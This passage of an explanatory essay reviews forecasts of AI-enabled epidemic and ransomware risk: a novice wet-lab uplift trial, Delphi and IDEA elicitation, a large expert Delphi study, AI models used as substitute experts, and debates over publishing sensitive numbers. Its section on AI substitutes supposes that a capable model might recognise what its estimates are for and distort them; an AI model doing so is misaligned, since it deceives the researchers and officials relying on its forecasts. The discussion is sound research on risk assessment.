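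Yet when the institute surveyed 77 people later in 2025, the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels were different, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. The later group may have thought the test mattered less than the earlier one did. A sponsor that collects "if this happens" forecasts should still ask again once the event has happened, because experts may have changed their minds.

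The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The later survey asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Everyone worked alone with minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.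 Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists:

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
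| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Bad luck is very unlikely to explain why the forecasts for the AI group were too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 people would have been expected to finish, and a result of four or fewer would have been almost impossible. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer people would finish only about 0.4% of the time. The forecast for the internet-only group was much better. If the true rate was 12%, five or fewer people would finish about 9% of the time.

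Superforecasters came closer than virologists mainly because they expected beginners to find the work hard. They were not clearly better at judging how much AI would help. Their median forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The trial was too small to rule out either, since its 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The gap between the two groups of forecasters is also uncertain, because another 17 virologists could easily have given a different median.

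### How experts can be too low on one and too high on the other

The test measured an AI system's knowledge, while the trial measured what a beginner could do with its help. Suppose success requires finding the right instructions and then carrying them out by hand. If AI raises the chance of finding them from 60% to 90%, but a beginner can carry them out only 10% of the time, overall success rises from 6% to 9%. In a group of 77, that is about two more successes, probably too few for a trial of this size to detect. The same AI could still get an excellent score on a test of whether it can provide the right instructions.

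The trial's detailed records fit this explanation fairly well. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But participants struggled to get accurate answers for one core task, on which the models often made mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The second error may partly have been a reaction to the first, though nobody has tested this. By the time of the later survey, forecasters could have read that AI had passed the virology test years earlier than forecast, and some may have assumed that practical help would arrive just as fast.

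The trial also can't show that AI gives attackers little help. It used models that are now more than a year old, and its participants were beginners with eight weeks to work. Someone who already had the manual skills might benefit more from better instructions.

### What changed when forecasters saw the result

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's result and one another's predictions. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1% in the first round, and Parry and colleagues report that this range became much narrower in the second.

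This convergence doesn't show that the new estimates were better. Everyone received the result and the other forecasts at the same time, so nobody can tell which brought the estimates closer together. In the herding experiments described earlier, people who saw others' answers often moved towards them without the group becoming more accurate.

Forecasters seem to have relied heavily on the one result they had seen when predicting the outcome of a 2026 repeat of the trial. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points, even without a year of progress in AI.

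Forecasters said they would change their minds if a repeat produced a different result. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median outbreak forecast would rise to 0.7%. They evidently thought many obstacles would remain after the laboratory work, since a fivefold increase in the success rate would only roughly double their estimate of the risk.

### The Delphi and IDEA procedures

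Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert privately gives an estimate and her reasons. The organiser then sends everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons, without names, and invites them to revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

Suppose five experts put the chance of an event at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 40%, an average of 10%. The fifth explains that she counted accidents. The others point out that the question covers only deliberate acts, so she cuts her estimate to 4%, and the average falls to 2.8%. But if she had answered 40% because she had watched an unreleased model succeed, she couldn't have told the others why. They would have seen an unexplained outlier, and she might have felt pressure to move her estimate towards theirs.

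IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, is a version of Delphi in which the experts talk to one another. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it to estimate each part of a larger risk, such as how many groups will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed. It has four steps:

1. Each expert makes a private estimate.
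2. The experts discuss their estimates as a group.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates.

For each quantity, an expert gives her best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. Superforecasters join the discussion to question the experts' reasoning, because many experts have little practice with probabilities.

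The first round of either procedure is a sealed poll. The second is more like a members-only price, since every participant has seen what the group thinks. A sponsor that wanted to keep the forecast from its own experts would have to stop after the first round, though it could still clear up misunderstandings by sending out corrected wording without any numbers or reasons.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

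*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Delphi study on AI risk. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 finished all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, along with unsigned reasons. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert judged how severe the harm would be by 2030 only for the kinds they knew about.

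The experts estimated that dangerous AI capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments made no extra effort, and that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks had a 21.0% chance. They put both chances at about 12% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

A 21.5% chance over five years is nearly 5% a year, about sixteen times the 0.3% in the epidemic surveys. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of a catastrophe, which included financial losses above $100 billion and severe damage to democracy as well as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

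The results also depend on the type of average. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If three-quarters of a panel answered 5% and the rest answered 70%, the mean would be about 21% and the median 5%. The experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds, so the 21.5% isn't necessarily a figure that most of them accepted.

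### Forecasts of cyber capabilities

Experts on cyberattacks have more data than experts on biological attacks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), cyber experts can consult decades of incident records, while there have been almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks. The cyber records are less useful for judging AI's contribution, because they seldom show whether the attacker used AI.

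*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied IDEA to one type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. For each of a series of increasingly difficult test tasks, experts assumed it was the hardest task an AI system could do. They then estimated how often attackers with that system would succeed and how much damage they would cause. These forecasts can stay useful even if AI improves faster than expected, because they don't depend on a date.

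The experts' probability estimates were fairly close together, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied far more. The experts also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder, so the forecasts were least certain for the most capable systems. The study used AI-generated estimates for eight other kinds of attack, and found that the best AI systems of 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine kinds overall. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

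The work was slow because each expert had to make about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then review them after an online workshop. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. A sponsor with a secret question would also risk revealing it in the invitations to the 34 who didn't take part.

### AI systems as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce, researchers have tried using AI systems in their place. In the cyber study, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and averaged the answers it gave in each role. Its probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but it predicted a smaller increase in total risk and gave narrower ranges, especially for the most capable systems.

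Agreement with human experts is a weak test of accuracy, given how wrong human experts were about both the virology test and the laboratory trial. Five roles played by one model also draw on the same training data, so extremizing their average would wrongly treat them as independent sources.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these substitutes. Some participants were concerned that the method was new and lacked evidence, but there was also strong interest in testing it, because people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are scarce and expensive. The paper also raises a concern about circularity, because the system making the estimate is the same kind of system whose danger is in question. A more capable model might recognise what its answers will be used for and distort them. Officials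 might also distrust even an accurate forecast if no human expert endorsed it.

The participants considered superforecasters as another substitute, but doubted whether they could handle highly technical questions. Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial's success rates better than virologists did, which is modest evidence in their favour.

A sponsor that wants secrecy can run an AI panel on its own computers, with no human members who might leak the forecast. But if the sponsor uses a public model and public information, an adversary can ask the same model the same question and get much the same forecast. Keeping the forecast secret helps only if the sponsor gives the model information that others don't have, such as a developer's unpublished test results.

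### What the studies published and withheld

The clearest example of screening for hazards is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 forecasters try to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, explains that the organisers worried about what people might come up with while discussing catastrophic pathogens. They therefore moved those questions to separate surveys before and after the main tournament, where participants gave only numbers, without written reasons.

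The organisers then published the medians. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%, and the seven biorisk experts who answered put it at about 1%. The organisers evidently considered the reasons more dangerous than the numbers. But the precaution left no written reasons, so nobody can tell why the experts' figure was more than 80 times the superforecasters'.

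The screening also left questions about smaller biological attacks and laboratory leaks in the main tournament. Williams summarised the teams' arguments about these questions, including why many forecasters thought biological weapons had little strategic value.

Other researchers have published much more. Saeri and colleagues released all their data, with the experts' names removed from the answers. The cyber study ranked fourteen broad stages of an attack by how much AI helps with each. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how far AI could raise the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. Righetti also published the assumptions behind each step and an online calculator for changing them. In its summary of the 2025 epidemic survey, the institute doesn't mention screening the questions, though someone may have done so.

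Murray and colleagues argue for publishing specific numbers because this lets other experts find exactly where they disagree. The workshop participants preferred a compromise, sharing general findings with the public but detailed scenarios and sensitive numbers only with trusted technical bodies. They also thought that a risk model's structure would often be more useful to share than its numbers, and less sensitive.

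### Whether publishing the medians did harm

None of these studies reports any harm from publication. This is weak evidence of safety, because harm would be very hard to detect. If publishing a median doubled the annual chance of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 0.6%, the chance of seeing one within five years would rise from 1.5% to 3%, so there would most likely be no major epidemic either way. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but investigators could rarely tell that an attacker had chosen a method because of a forecast.

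A better reason to think the medians did little damage is that an attacker can't learn a method from a bare probability. The cyber study's ranking of attack stages is closer to a forecast that could help an attacker find a method faster, but the stages are so broad that the ranking probably wouldn't save much time.

There is one clear example of a forecast being useful. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* compared current models with virologists because the experts it surveyed had linked AI matching virologists to a fivefold increase in risk. The comparison showed that AI had already reached that level. The survey team made the comparison itself and could have done so without publishing the forecast, but publication mattered for everyone else who might need to respond.

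### Why these studies can't settle whether to hide a price

None of these studies involved a market price, and participants couldn't profit by correcting the group's forecast. The studies therefore can't show whether hiding that forecast would make people worse at correcting it or lead them to do more research of their own.

These studies also don't provide a fair comparison between sealed and visible forecasts. In the Delphi study and the ransomware exercise, everyone answered alone first and then saw the group's views. Any change in the second round could come from those views, the reasons given for them, or having more time to think. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers sealed some questions and opened others to discussion, but they chose which ones by subject, so differences between the two sets could come from either the subject or the secrecy.

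The laboratory trial offered a better opportunity to measure how much of the convergence came from seeing other people's forecasts. Parry and colleagues could have shown all 65 returning forecasters the result, but shown the other forecasts to only a random half of them. Comparing the two halves still couldn't have shown which was more accurate about an outbreak in 2028.

Too few of the questions have known answers. Most of the forecasts concern events in 2028 or 2030, or situations that may never arise, which raises the scoring problems discussed earlier. Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters by accuracy on twelve questions. The experiment proposed earlier, which splits one panel at random, would need about 400.
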